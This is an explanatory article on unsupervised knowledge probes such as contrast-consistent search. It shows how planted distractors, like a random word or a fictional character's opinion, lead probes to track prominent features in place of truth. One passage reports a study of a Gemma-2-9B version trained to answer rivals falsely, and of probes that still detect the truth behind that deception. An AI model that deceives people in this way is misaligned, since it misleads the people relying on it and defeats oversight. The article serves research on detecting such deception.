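# Unsupervised knowledge probes that learn prominent features instead of truth

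## What do unsupervised knowledge probes do, and how can one tell that a probe has learned the wrong thing?

While a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word at each layer of the network. Activations carry information about the text, such as its language and tone, and often about whether a statement in it is true. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one such property. Most probes learn from labelled examples, but an unsupervised knowledge probe searches without labels for a direction in the space of activations that separates true statements from false ones. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), dates from 2022. Experiments since 2023 have shown that such a probe can learn some other prominent feature of the text instead of truth.

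"Knowledge" here is shorthand for the real-world information that a model encodes, as in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). The paper's argument does not depend on whether a model believes anything.

A probe trained with labels is easier to train and usually more accurate, but it depends on people knowing the right answers. Where people are mistaken, a probe that fits their labels will fit the mistakes too, and where nobody knows the answer there are no labels to fit. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) starts from two similar problems in training language models. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised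 Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) adds that avoiding human labels may be the only way to tell a model's own knowledge apart from its representation of what humans know.

### From a question to a pair of activations

The procedure starts with questions that have two mutually exclusive answers, such as yes-or-no questions or whether a film review is positive or negative. The researcher writes out each question with both answers, so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and the word that differs between them is the answer word. One text must be true and the other false, but the researcher does not need to know which.

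The model then processes each half separately, and the researcher records the activations at the last token (a token is a word or word fragment that the model processes as one unit), when the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. The researcher can choose which layer to record. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, while Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The recorded activations form one vector for each half of the pair, $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" half and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" half. The model's weights stay fixed, and the probe does not use the answer the model would have given.

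These two vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; and one text is true and the other false. The first difference is large and of no use, so the next step tries to get rid of it:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \frac{\phi(x^+)-\mu^+}{\sigma^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \frac{\phi(x^-)-\mu^-}{\sigma^-}$$

Here $\mu^+$ and $\sigma^+$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations of all the "Yes" halves, and $\mu^-$ and $\sigma^-$ are the same for the "No" halves. This is whole-set normalisation, because the averages run over the entire dataset. Subtracting the mean is the important step. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but consider rescaling less essential. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) uses the same procedure on newer models but only subtracts the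 mean.

The subtraction removes the answer word but keeps the truth if the dataset is balanced. Suppose that ending in "Yes" shifts every activation by the same vector. The mean of the "Yes" halves then contains that whole shift, so subtracting the mean removes it. If equal numbers of "Yes" halves are true and false, their truth contributions cancel in the mean, so subtracting it leaves them in place. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question, the answer word and the truth would coincide, and by this reasoning the subtraction would remove both. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can make the method fail, so a supposedly label-free method may depend on the balance of the labels.

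### The CCS loss, with one pair worked through

A CCS probe turns a normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x) + b\big)$$

The vector $\theta$ is the direction that the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The intended reading of $p(x)$ is the probability that text $x$ is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the following loss small, on average, over all contrast pairs:

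$$L_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is based on the rule that the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to one. The confidence term is included because a probe could satisfy consistency by outputting 0.5 for every question.

Suppose the probe assigns $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$ to a pair. These add up to 1.1 rather than 1, so they are slightly inconsistent, and the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The probe's answer depends on the average of its two estimates for "Yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which is $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$. This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". The same calculations for other outputs give the following results.

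| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The row with 0.4 reflects an asymmetry in the loss. Among probes that give every text the same number, 0.4 gives the lowest loss, although nothing about the problem favours low numbers. The confidence term as written rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version in their experiments, which squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. For the worked pair, the smallest is 0.1, so the confidence term drops from 0.04 to 0.01.

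A CCS probe can classify well even when its loss is high. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the loss of trained probes on pairs they had not seen and found that it was sometimes above 0.20, worse than guessing 0.4 every time. The probes often rated both halves of a pair true, or both false. They still classified well because the averaged prediction can fall on the correct side of 0.5 even when one of the two probabilities is badly wrong. The loss's confidence term is meant to rule out the empty solution of answering 0.5 every time, but it also affects accuracy in other ways. When Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the term and blocked that solution by other means, accuracy on film reviews fell from 87% to 58%.

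Training starts from random values of $\theta$, so different starts (seeds) can produce different probes. Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Farquhar and colleagues trained fifty times and reported every run. Reporting every run shows how often the same data and loss produce different probes, which the lowest-loss run alone can't show.

### Two simpler probes, and the choice of sign

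Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency or confidence term. It takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$ for each pair and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Pairs on one side of zero along that direction get one answer, and pairs on the other side get the other. Papers often call this probe CRC-TPC. Farquhar and colleagues added k-means, which sorts the same differences into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearer of two centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

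None of the three methods can tell which side is "true". The first two rows of the table show why in the case of CCS: swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 and reverses the answer. PCA yields a line with no preferred end, and k-means yields two clusters without names. Researchers settle the matter afterwards, with labels. They score the probe both ways and keep whichever reading gives an accuracy above 0.5. (Canavan and colleagues do the equivalent with AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks true items above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.)

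Deciding which side of a probe means "true" takes a single bit of information from the test labels. As a result, accuracies in this literature run from 50 to 100%, and a probe that gets every question wrong scores 100%. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to avoid using labels here. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and the side it lands on is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Most later experiments use the labels instead.

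The choice of sign also means that a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a random probe, not with 50%. A random direction usually has a slight positive or negative correlation with the truth, and choosing the sign afterwards turns either into a score above 50%. Roger found that untrained CCS probes, left at their random starting values, averaged 75% on some easy datasets, selected because a supervised probe reached at least 90% on them. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

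The ceiling is the score of that supervised probe, an ordinary logistic regression trained with the correct answers on the activations of both halves. It indicates how much about the truth a linear probe could have extracted. Farquhar and colleagues report the ceiling on the training data, which is more generous than accuracy on new examples.

### What the 2022 experiments claimed

CCS searches for consistent and confident directions, and its loss contains nothing about truth. The case for it therefore depended on an empirical guess by Burns and colleagues that truth satisfies consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If the guess is right, the search should find the truth, or at worst a short list of candidates.

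Their results looked encouraging. They tested six models on ten datasets, covering sentiment, topic classification, textual inference, story completion and question answering. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 67.2% when they asked the models directly and compared the probabilities of the two answers, with a correction so that each answer came up equally often. The supervised ceiling was 83.7%. CCS's accuracy varied widely between models. It averaged 82.1% for UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, but 61.7% for GPT-J, an ordinary text predictor and so the closest of the group to how later language models start out.

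Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the most suggestive finding, because the probe seemed to recover knowledge that the model's output no longer reflected. But they report in a footnote that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have hurt the direct answers merely by being unfamiliar.

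The PCA probe's 70.1% fits the guess least well, because PCA ignores consistency yet came within about one point of the method built on it. Burns and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that truth is salient (varies strongly across the dataset) and hence easy to find. But if a probe finds the truth because the truth happens to vary most, then in a dataset where something else varies more, the probe should find that instead.

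### Planting a distractor

Unsupervised probes are motivated by questions whose answers are unknown, so nobody can check whether a probe has learned the wrong feature. Such a probe still classifies confidently and gives no warning, which is why Canavan and colleagues call these failures silent. Researchers can test for them by using questions with known answers and altering the text.

Farquhar and colleagues randomly divide the questions into two equal groups and insert a different piece of text, called a distractor, into each. The distractor may be an irrelevant word or something closer to ordinary prose. In their first experiment it was an irrelevant word, and the probes' outputs often depended on that word instead of the review. Both halves of a contrast pair contain the same distractor, and the random division makes it unrelated to the correct answer. The researchers then measure the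 trained probe's ground-truth accuracy, which is how often its output matches the correct answer, and its distractor accuracy, which is how often its output matches the distractor.

Suppose a dataset has 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, with one word appended to 25 of each kind and another word appended to the rest. The first word counts as "positive" and the second as "negative". A probe that follows the sentiment perfectly has a ground-truth accuracy of 100% and a distractor accuracy of 50%, while a probe that follows the word perfectly scores 50% and 100%. On the 50 reviews where sentiment and word agree, a probe's output matches both or neither, and on the other 50 it matches exactly one. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most 150%, so a probe with 100% distractor accuracy must have 50% ground-truth accuracy. A probe can also score 75% on both, for example by answering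 "positive" only when the review and the word are both positive.

Only the reviews on which the two labels disagree provide evidence about which feature the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) applies the same principle to supervised probes. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to predict the true bit only from conversations with allies could instead be detecting the answer the game prescribes, because the two labels are identical in every training example. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to answer every rival falsely, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth, and therefore 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation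 detected the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that the activations still contained information about the truth.

### Why a low score is not enough

Poor ground-truth accuracy does not by itself show that a probe has learned a distractor. The model may not represent the answer at all, in which case the supervised probe fails too. Training may also reach a poor solution from some starting values. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on nine datasets with thirty seeds each, using Llama-2-7B. On one textual-inference dataset, accuracy at the answer word averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On another, RTE, it averaged 54%, close to chance, although nobody had planted a distractor.

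Laurito and colleagues' results with random words are a more convincing case of capture. The supervised probe reached an accuracy of 0.94, so the information was available, but the CCS and PCA probes scored only 0.53 and 0.51 against the truth. The CCS probes scored high when they were instead scored against the inserted words. The comparison with unaltered prompts also matters, because if a probe was already at chance on those prompts, the insertion did not lower its accuracy.

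Farquhar and colleagues report a case that falls short of this standard. With T5-11B on a topic classification dataset, all the unsupervised methods scored around chance, although logistic regression could solve the task. They suggest that the truth was encoded but perhaps not salient enough for the probes to pick up. The probes may equally have learned some third, unlabelled feature, and one cannot tell from the two accuracies whether they did or found nothing at all.

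## What happens when a random word is added to every prompt?

In their first experiment, from December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added an irrelevant word to film reviews and trained probes on the resulting activations. They had proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, even an irrelevant one, some probe follows that property and has the lowest possible CCS loss. But the proof allows probes of any shape, so they used the experiment to test whether a linear probe trained on real activations would follow such a property.

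### The prompt with and without the word

The reviews come from IMDb, one of the ten datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. The model is Chinchilla-70B, a plain text predictor without further training to follow instructions. The default prompt presents a review, asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and ends with the answer word. The modified prompt adds a full stop, a space and one more word, which is "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. With an invented review in the template, a contrast pair looks like this:

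| | Default prompt | Modified prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" half | Consider the following example: The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through. Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is positive | Consider the following example: The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through. Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana |
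| "Negative" half | Consider the following example: The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through. Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is negative | Consider the following example: The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through. Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is negative. Banana |

Both halves end in the same word, so the word doesn't indicate which half is true. For a review from the other group, the halves would end in "positive. Shed" and "negative. Shed".

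Everything else followed the usual procedure. The researchers balanced the positive and negative reviews, dropped any pair longer than 512 tokens, and recorded activations at the last token in layer 30. They applied whole-set normalisation to the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews together and ran CCS, the PCA probe and k-means with fifty seeds each. They used an untrained random probe as the lower baseline and logistic regression as the upper baseline.

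The added word also changes where the probe gets its input. The last token is part of the answer word in the default prompt, but part of "Banana" or "Shed" in the modified one. Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so the added word would have made no difference if the researchers had recorded activations at the answer word. Recording at the end of the text is standard practice, but it puts the distractor where it can affect the probe most.

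The modified prompt contains a distractor, and its activations also come from a later position. The change of position alone could in principle lower the probes' accuracy on sentiment. Their scores on the added word largely rule out this explanation, since a change of position would not by itself make probes sort reviews into "Banana" and "Shed".

### Accuracy on the review and on the word

All three unsupervised methods scored well against the true sentiment with the default prompts. Adding the random word reduced ground-truth accuracy to about 50%, the lowest possible score. The paper shows most of these results as plots, so the descriptions below use words instead of numbers.

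| Method | Sentiment, default prompt | Sentiment, modified prompt | Added word, modified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA probe | High | About 50% | High |
| K-means | High | About 50% | High |
| CCS | High | About 50% | Split: many seeds at 100%, others far lower |
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | High | High | Not applicable |

A probe that identifies the added word with 100% accuracy gives the same answer to a glowing review and a scathing one if both end in "Banana". It can do this because the activations also reflect how the added word combines with the answer word, and that combination differs between the two halves of a pair.

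Laurito and colleagues' probes failed in the same way on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, with words drawn at random from a standard collection of English text, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular words "Banana" and "Shed".

### Fifty CCS runs with different outcomes

The PCA probe and k-means gave much the same results across random seeds. This is expected for the PCA probe because a dataset normally has only one direction of greatest variance, and the seed affects only how the software approximates it. The CCS results varied by seed. Farquhar and colleagues describe them as bimodal, with a substantial number of seeds producing probes that matched the added word perfectly and another group producing probes that did not.

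What the other group learned is less clear. In a podcast interview with Vikrant Varma, a co-author of the paper, Filan (2024) read the plot as showing that some runs scored 85 to 90% or more on the word. Others scored 85 to 90% on the sentiment, though the paper's own summary gives 50%, and the rest were near 50% on both. Varma agreed that some probes seemed to follow neither feature, but he did not know what they followed instead. In this and other experiments, the team had looked through examples that failed CCS probes had grouped together and had struggled to explain the groupings.

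CCS failed in the runs near 50% on both measures, but only the runs that score high on the word are evidence that it followed the word. The experiment therefore supports a stronger conclusion about the PCA probe and k-means, which followed the word consistently, than about CCS, which followed it in many runs.

Burns and colleagues keep only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which would have hidden the split. This rule is meant to discard bad runs, but here it may have selected them. Varma thought, from memory and without giving figures, that the probes that followed the added word had the lower loss. The plots fit this, since the word separates the points more cleanly than the sentiment does. If each run had a 30% chance of following the word, and those runs always had the lowest loss, the rule would select one of them from a batch of ten about 97% of the time.

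A more modest hope behind CCS was that the search would at worst return a short list of candidates that included the truth. If Filan's reading of the plot is right, a few of the fifty runs did find the sentiment, but others found a nonsense word or something unexplained. Without labels, the obvious way to choose between these candidates is to compare their losses, and by Varma's account the loss was lower for the nonsense word.

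### What the plots show

Farquhar and colleagues also used PCA to plot the activations in three dimensions. Each point has one of two colours, depending on the sentiment of the review, and a light or dark shade, depending on the added word.

With the default prompts, positive and negative reviews largely fall on opposite sides of the first axis, which is why the PCA probe, which uses that axis, scored well. With the modified prompts, the most prominent division is between "Banana" and "Shed", shown as light and dark. The reviews still group by sentiment, shown by colour, but less prominently. In Laurito and colleagues' plots for Mistral-7B, the first axis also separates the reviews by sentiment before the change and by added word after it.

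The plots and the PCA probe come from the same calculation, so the plots don't independently confirm that the probe follows the word. They are more informative about sentiment, because reviews with the same sentiment still lie near one another when the main division is by word, even though PCA uses no labels.

### Why the supervised ceiling matters

The 50% accuracy on the sentiment could be explained without capture if the odd word at the end of the prompt disrupted whatever Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict text, was computing. Varma suggested that text on the internet sometimes breaks off into a random word repeated over and over, and that a model trained on such text may continue in the same way. If the activations at "Banana" no longer contained any information about the review, no probe could recover the sentiment from them, and the failure would be due to the model rather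 than the search.

Logistic regression could still separate positive reviews from negative ones using the same activations. If its score can be trusted, the sentiment was available in a form that a linear probe can use, and the unsupervised methods learned something else.

The proviso is needed because the ceiling for Chinchilla was measured on the training reviews. An activation vector has thousands of entries, and the classifier has a weight for each entry in both halves of the pair. A classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so a high training score alone proves little. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping 40% of each dataset for testing. Laurito and colleagues kept back 30% of the reviews, so the high accuracy of their supervised probe on Mistral-7B, with the random words in place, was measured on new reviews.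 For Chinchilla, the grouping by sentiment in the plots also suggests that the activations still encode sentiment, and this grouping can't be an artefact of fitting labels.

The experiment doesn't compare the probe with the answers the model gives when asked directly. Laurito and colleagues note that this comparison is impractical because the added word comes after the answer, so the model would have to supply the answer first. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can miss information the activations contain, but not whether the model's own answers would have been any better.

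### How much an artificial word can show

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the CCS loss. A single counterexample is enough to damage that argument, and a random choice between "Banana" and "Shed" is a good one because nobody can argue that it is a form of knowledge. Someone could have argued that if the probes had followed a richer feature of the reviews.

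The experiment is a much weaker guide to how often capture happens, because nearly every detail favours the distractor. The word is always present and never ambiguous, whereas reviews can be mixed and a few may be mislabelled. Filan suggested this as a reason why probes that follow the word might reach a lower loss, and Varma agreed. The even split between "Banana" and "Shed" also favours the distractor, because a feature present in a fraction $p$ of the texts has a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at one half. If only one review in twenty had ended in "Banana" and the rest in "Shed", the variance due to the word would have been about a fifth as large.

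The oddness of the word probably matters too. Varma thought that an out-of-place word inevitably affects a model without instruction tuning, and expected it to affect instruction-tuned models less.

Even with all these advantages, the random word was not always what the probes learned. When Farquhar and colleagues appended the same two words to a topic classification dataset, the PCA probe and k-means still did well on the true topic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the results roughly resembled those on IMDb, but accuracy was not high even with the default prompts, so it had less room to fall.

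Farquhar and colleagues say that such a drastic feature is unlikely to occur in a real dataset, and they give this as the reason for their next experiment. Canavan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that irrelevant tokens can easily lead a probe to learn them instead of correctness, but they also built more realistic datasets for their own tests.

The failure is easier to detect in this artificial setup, though, than it would be in real data. A probe that follows the randomly assigned word drops to 50% accuracy, so anyone with labels can see that it has failed. Laurito and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain many salient features nobody has noticed, and that some may be correlated with the truth. If such a feature agreed with the truth on 90% of the questions, a probe that had learned only that feature would score 90%.

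## What happens when the prompt contains someone's opinion?

Real datasets rarely have a random word like "Banana" at the end of half their entries, but many contain people's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replaced the random word with the opinion of a fictional character called Alice. In one experiment, Alice states her opinion of each film review directly. In the other, the prompt describes a habit of hers that determines her answer.

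### Alice's view of each review

This experiment uses the same reviews, model (Chinchilla-70B) and layer as the random-word experiment. The modified prompt describes Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews, and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. In a random half of the dataset, the review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive", and in the other half by "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt then continues with "What do you think?" The two versions in each contrast pair give the same opinion from Alice, but one ends with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative". Because the researchers assign Alice's opinion at random, she is right only about half the time, even though the prompt describes her as an expert.

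Alice's opinion comes before the answer word, whereas "banana" came after it. The researchers record activations at the last token, which is now part of the answer word, so those activations can contain a trace of the opinion only if the model carried it forward. This removes one oddity of the random-word experiment, in which the probe took its input from the planted word itself.

All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS no longer learned different features depending on the seed. With the random words, training enough CCS probes might have produced a few that followed the sentiment, but here more runs would mostly have produced more probes that followed Alice's opinion. In the PCA plot, the reviews group mainly by her opinion and, within each group, by sentiment. Logistic regression could still recover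 the sentiment, though only its training accuracy is known.

The default prompt doesn't mention Alice and words the question differently, so some of the drop in ground-truth accuracy could come from the new wording. But as with the random words, this would not explain the high scores on the planted feature.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion influenced only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B. On an instruction-tuned model, Farquhar and colleagues got a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion.

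### Belief, or two matching words?

The natural description of this result is that the probes learned what Alice believes. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that a much duller feature would explain it equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" occurs once in Alice's opinion and once at the end of the prompt, and the probes may only detect whether the two words are the same. There are four possible combinations:

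| Alice's word | Answer word | Is the answer right, according to Alice? | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Yes | Yes |
| positive | negative | No | No |
| negative | positive | No | No |
| negative | negative | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are identical. If Alice calls a review negative, a probe for her belief should output a number near 0 for the half ending in "positive" and a number near 1 for the half ending in "negative". The averaged prediction is near 0, so the answer is "negative", which is Alice's view. A probe for matching words gives the same two numbers, because Alice's word differs from the final word in the first half and matches it in the second. Both probes have almost no CCS loss, since exactly one half of every pair gets a high probability. The review's actual sentiment doesn't affect either column, so listing it would double the rows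 without separating the two explanations.

A person's beliefs tend to obey the same consistency rules as the truth. For example, if Alice thinks a review is positive, she also thinks it is not negative. A future method that checked more such rules could therefore still learn her beliefs instead of the truth, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would. If the probe is only matching words, the problem is less worrying, because a stricter set of rules, applied to statements that don't repeat Alice's wording, might well exclude word matching.

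One could distinguish between the explanations by training a probe on the original prompts and testing it on prompts in which Alice's opinion contains a negation, such as "Alice thinks it is not positive". If the answer word is "positive", the words match but Alice would disagree with the answer. A probe that learned her belief would still predict her view with nearly 100% accuracy, while a probe that learned to match words would get it wrong nearly every time.

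A score near 50% would be inconclusive, because the probe might just fail on negated statements. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes, including CCS, failed to generalise to such statements. A test without negation would state Alice's view in other words, such as "Alice loved it" or "Alice hated it". A literal word-matching probe should then drop to chance. But "loved" and "positive" still match in meaning, so a probe that passed this test might only be comparing two evaluations. Checking for that would require a control in which the word expresses nobody's view, such as "The password is positive", where only a matching feature should respond.

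Alice's opinion might also change how the model represents the review itself. A probe that had found the direction for sentiment could then still give Alice's answer. Schouten and colleagues provide some reason to take this seriously. They trained truth probes, including CCS, on Llama-2 and OLMo models and applied them to statements that followed other statements. For example, "The children are wet" might follow a description of four children playing in water. The probes' outputs shifted with the preceding statement, as they should when it is relevant, but they often also shifted when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated statement or random characters. The researchers left specific people out of the datasets to keep the probes from picking up those people's beliefs, so the experiments don't indicate how much an opinion like Alice's would change a probe's output.

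A fairly easy check would be to train a probe on the default prompts, where it finds the sentiment, and then apply it to the prompts that include Alice's opinion. If it still classified the reviews by sentiment, the probes trained with Alice present must have learned a different direction. The success of logistic regression shows only that some direction separates the reviews by sentiment when Alice is present, and that might not be the same direction as in the default prompts.

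### The anti-capitalist Alice

In their other experiment with Alice, Farquhar and colleagues did not state her opinion of the item, so the answer word has no opinion word to match. They used DBpedia, a dataset of short texts in fourteen categories such as company, animal and film. Each question offers the correct category and one wrong category, in random order, as choices 1 and 2.

The prompt starts with three worked examples in which Alice picks the topic of a text, one about an album and two about companies. She gets all three right in the default version. In the modified version she still gets the album right but gets both companies wrong, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" even when it is the usual answer. The text to classify comes next, and the two halves of the contrast pair complete the sentence "Alice says" with "Choice 1" or "Choice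 2".

Unlike "Alice thinks it is positive", the introduction is the same for every item. To predict Alice's answer, a probe needs a feature that depends on both the topic of the text and her habit. The researchers call this an implicit opinion, although the last sentence before the new item is fairly explicit: "In the next example she again won't say Company."

### The even split and the choice of sign

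Half of the items in this experiment are about companies, and the other half come from the remaining thirteen categories. If all fourteen categories were equally common, Alice would be wrong about only one item in fourteen. A probe that had learned her answers perfectly would then be about 93% accurate and would look as if it had learned the truth. With the even split, such a probe is right only on the half that isn't about companies, and the researchers can report the two halves separately.

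However, the even split causes problems with the usual rule for choosing a probe's sign, which is to keep whichever reading scores above 50%. Suppose there are 50 company items and 50 others, and a probe matches Alice's answers with a few errors, getting 47 of the others and 2 of the company items right. Its score is 49 out of 100, so researchers using the rule would reverse all its answers to get 51. The reversed probe would be right on 48 company items and only 3 of the others, so a probe that had learned Alice's answers would look like one that works for companies and fails for everything else.

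Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the sign using only the non-company items, where Alice's answer is correct. The probe in the example scores 94% on those items, so it keeps its sign, and its 4% on company items then clearly shows that it tracks Alice's answer. A probe that had learned the real topic would score high on both.

### Half of the CCS probes followed her

With the default prompt, the unsupervised methods were accurate on both kinds of item. With the anti-capitalist prompt, almost half of the fifty CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company items, and the rest mostly gave the correct one. CCS remained fairly accurate on the other items, so the probes that got companies wrong had learned something that agrees with the truth except where Alice disagrees with it, rather than simply failing to train.

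The PCA probe and k-means mostly stayed correct on company items. In the random-word experiment, both had consistently followed the distractor, while CCS did so only some of the time. With opinions in the prompt, the direction of greatest variance apparently still tracked the topic, and CCS could settle on either of two solutions, depending on its starting values.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the PCA probe and k-means are still sensitive to the modified prompt. In the PCA plot for that prompt, the activations form four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the text is about a company. They suggest that a method that looks for clusters could have divided the items either way. The plot is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because its shading shows only whether a text is about a company, and a model can represent that without representing Alice's opinion. The division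 between company and non-company texts is already visible with the default prompt, but the anti-capitalist introduction made it more pronounced, so the prompt had some effect on the activations even where it had little effect on accuracy.

The CCS result resembles the situation people want unsupervised probes for. Suppose the researchers had reliable labels for the non-company items and none for companies. They would use the labels they had both to choose the probe's sign and to check its accuracy, and probes that had learned the topic would pass along with probes that had learned Alice's answers. The researchers would notice a problem only if they trained many probes and saw that different seeds disagreed on company items, and that disagreement would not show which group to trust.

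### Which sentence is supposed to be true?

The wording of both prompts makes it harder to say what the probes that followed Alice got wrong. In the DBpedia experiment, the text ends with a report of what Alice says. Given the rest of the prompt, she would name the wrong topic for a text about a company, so a true report of what she says would also name the wrong topic. A probe that correctly detected whether the final sentence is true would therefore follow Alice. The film-review prompt has a milder version of the same problem. It ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", after an introduction in which everyone copies Alice. If the unnamed speaker copies her too, the sentence that repeats her view is a true report of the speaker's opinion.

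The probes might also have learned whether the answer is the one the model predicts will come next. Chinchilla is trained only to predict text, and both prompts make Alice's answer a likely continuation. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, describe a similar ambiguity in probes trained on prompts that a model answers correctly. Such a probe could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two are the same in the training data.

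This weakens the inference that the model also holds a correct answer of its own and that the search picked Alice's instead. It doesn't make the probes more useful to someone who wants to know the sentiment of a review, because that person still gets Alice's opinion. Comparing the probes with Chinchilla's direct answers would help, and it would be easy because Alice's opinion comes before the answer word, so the model could just supply the next word. If the model's own answers matched Alice's opinion as often as the probes did, the expected-answer explanation would gain considerable support. Farquhar and colleagues instead compare the probes with random probes and logistic regression.

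### The search for mistaken beliefs

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a mistaken belief. In the film-review prompts, Alice holds mistaken beliefs, but matching words could explain the result. The DBpedia prompts rule out a match with a stated opinion, but in them Alice is avoiding a word she dislikes and isn't mistaken about anything.

The same researchers tried to fill this gap by building a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, then looking for probes whose outputs matched what people with that stance would believe. They found many inconsistent probes with low accuracy, and could not show that any of them had learned to predict those beliefs.

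The researchers considered several explanations for the failure. The hypothesis could be wrong. Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, or the code may have had a bug, and they thought each of these moderately likely. They thought it likely that the probes had not found any robust direction. They were sure that the probes generalised badly from the training data to the statements used to interpret them, and this alone may have caused the results.

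After the experiment, five of the researchers estimated how likely the hypothesis was to be correct, meaning that CCS can discover the beliefs of other people or characters. Most said about 90 to 95%, and one said 75%, all lower than before. A small reduction is reasonable, because an experiment with so many ways to go wrong is weak evidence against the hypothesis. But their remaining confidence comes mostly from an argument rather than a measurement. Farquhar and colleagues argue that representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model trained to predict text from the internet, and that any such representation would satisfy the consistency rules.

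*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) provides independent evidence that such representations exist. Linear probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B predicted both what the main character of a short story believes and what is actually true. Accuracy varied by model and task, and was generally higher for what was actually true. However, these probes were trained with labels for each kind of belief. Their success suggests that an unsupervised probe could learn a character's belief, but doesn't show how often one would.

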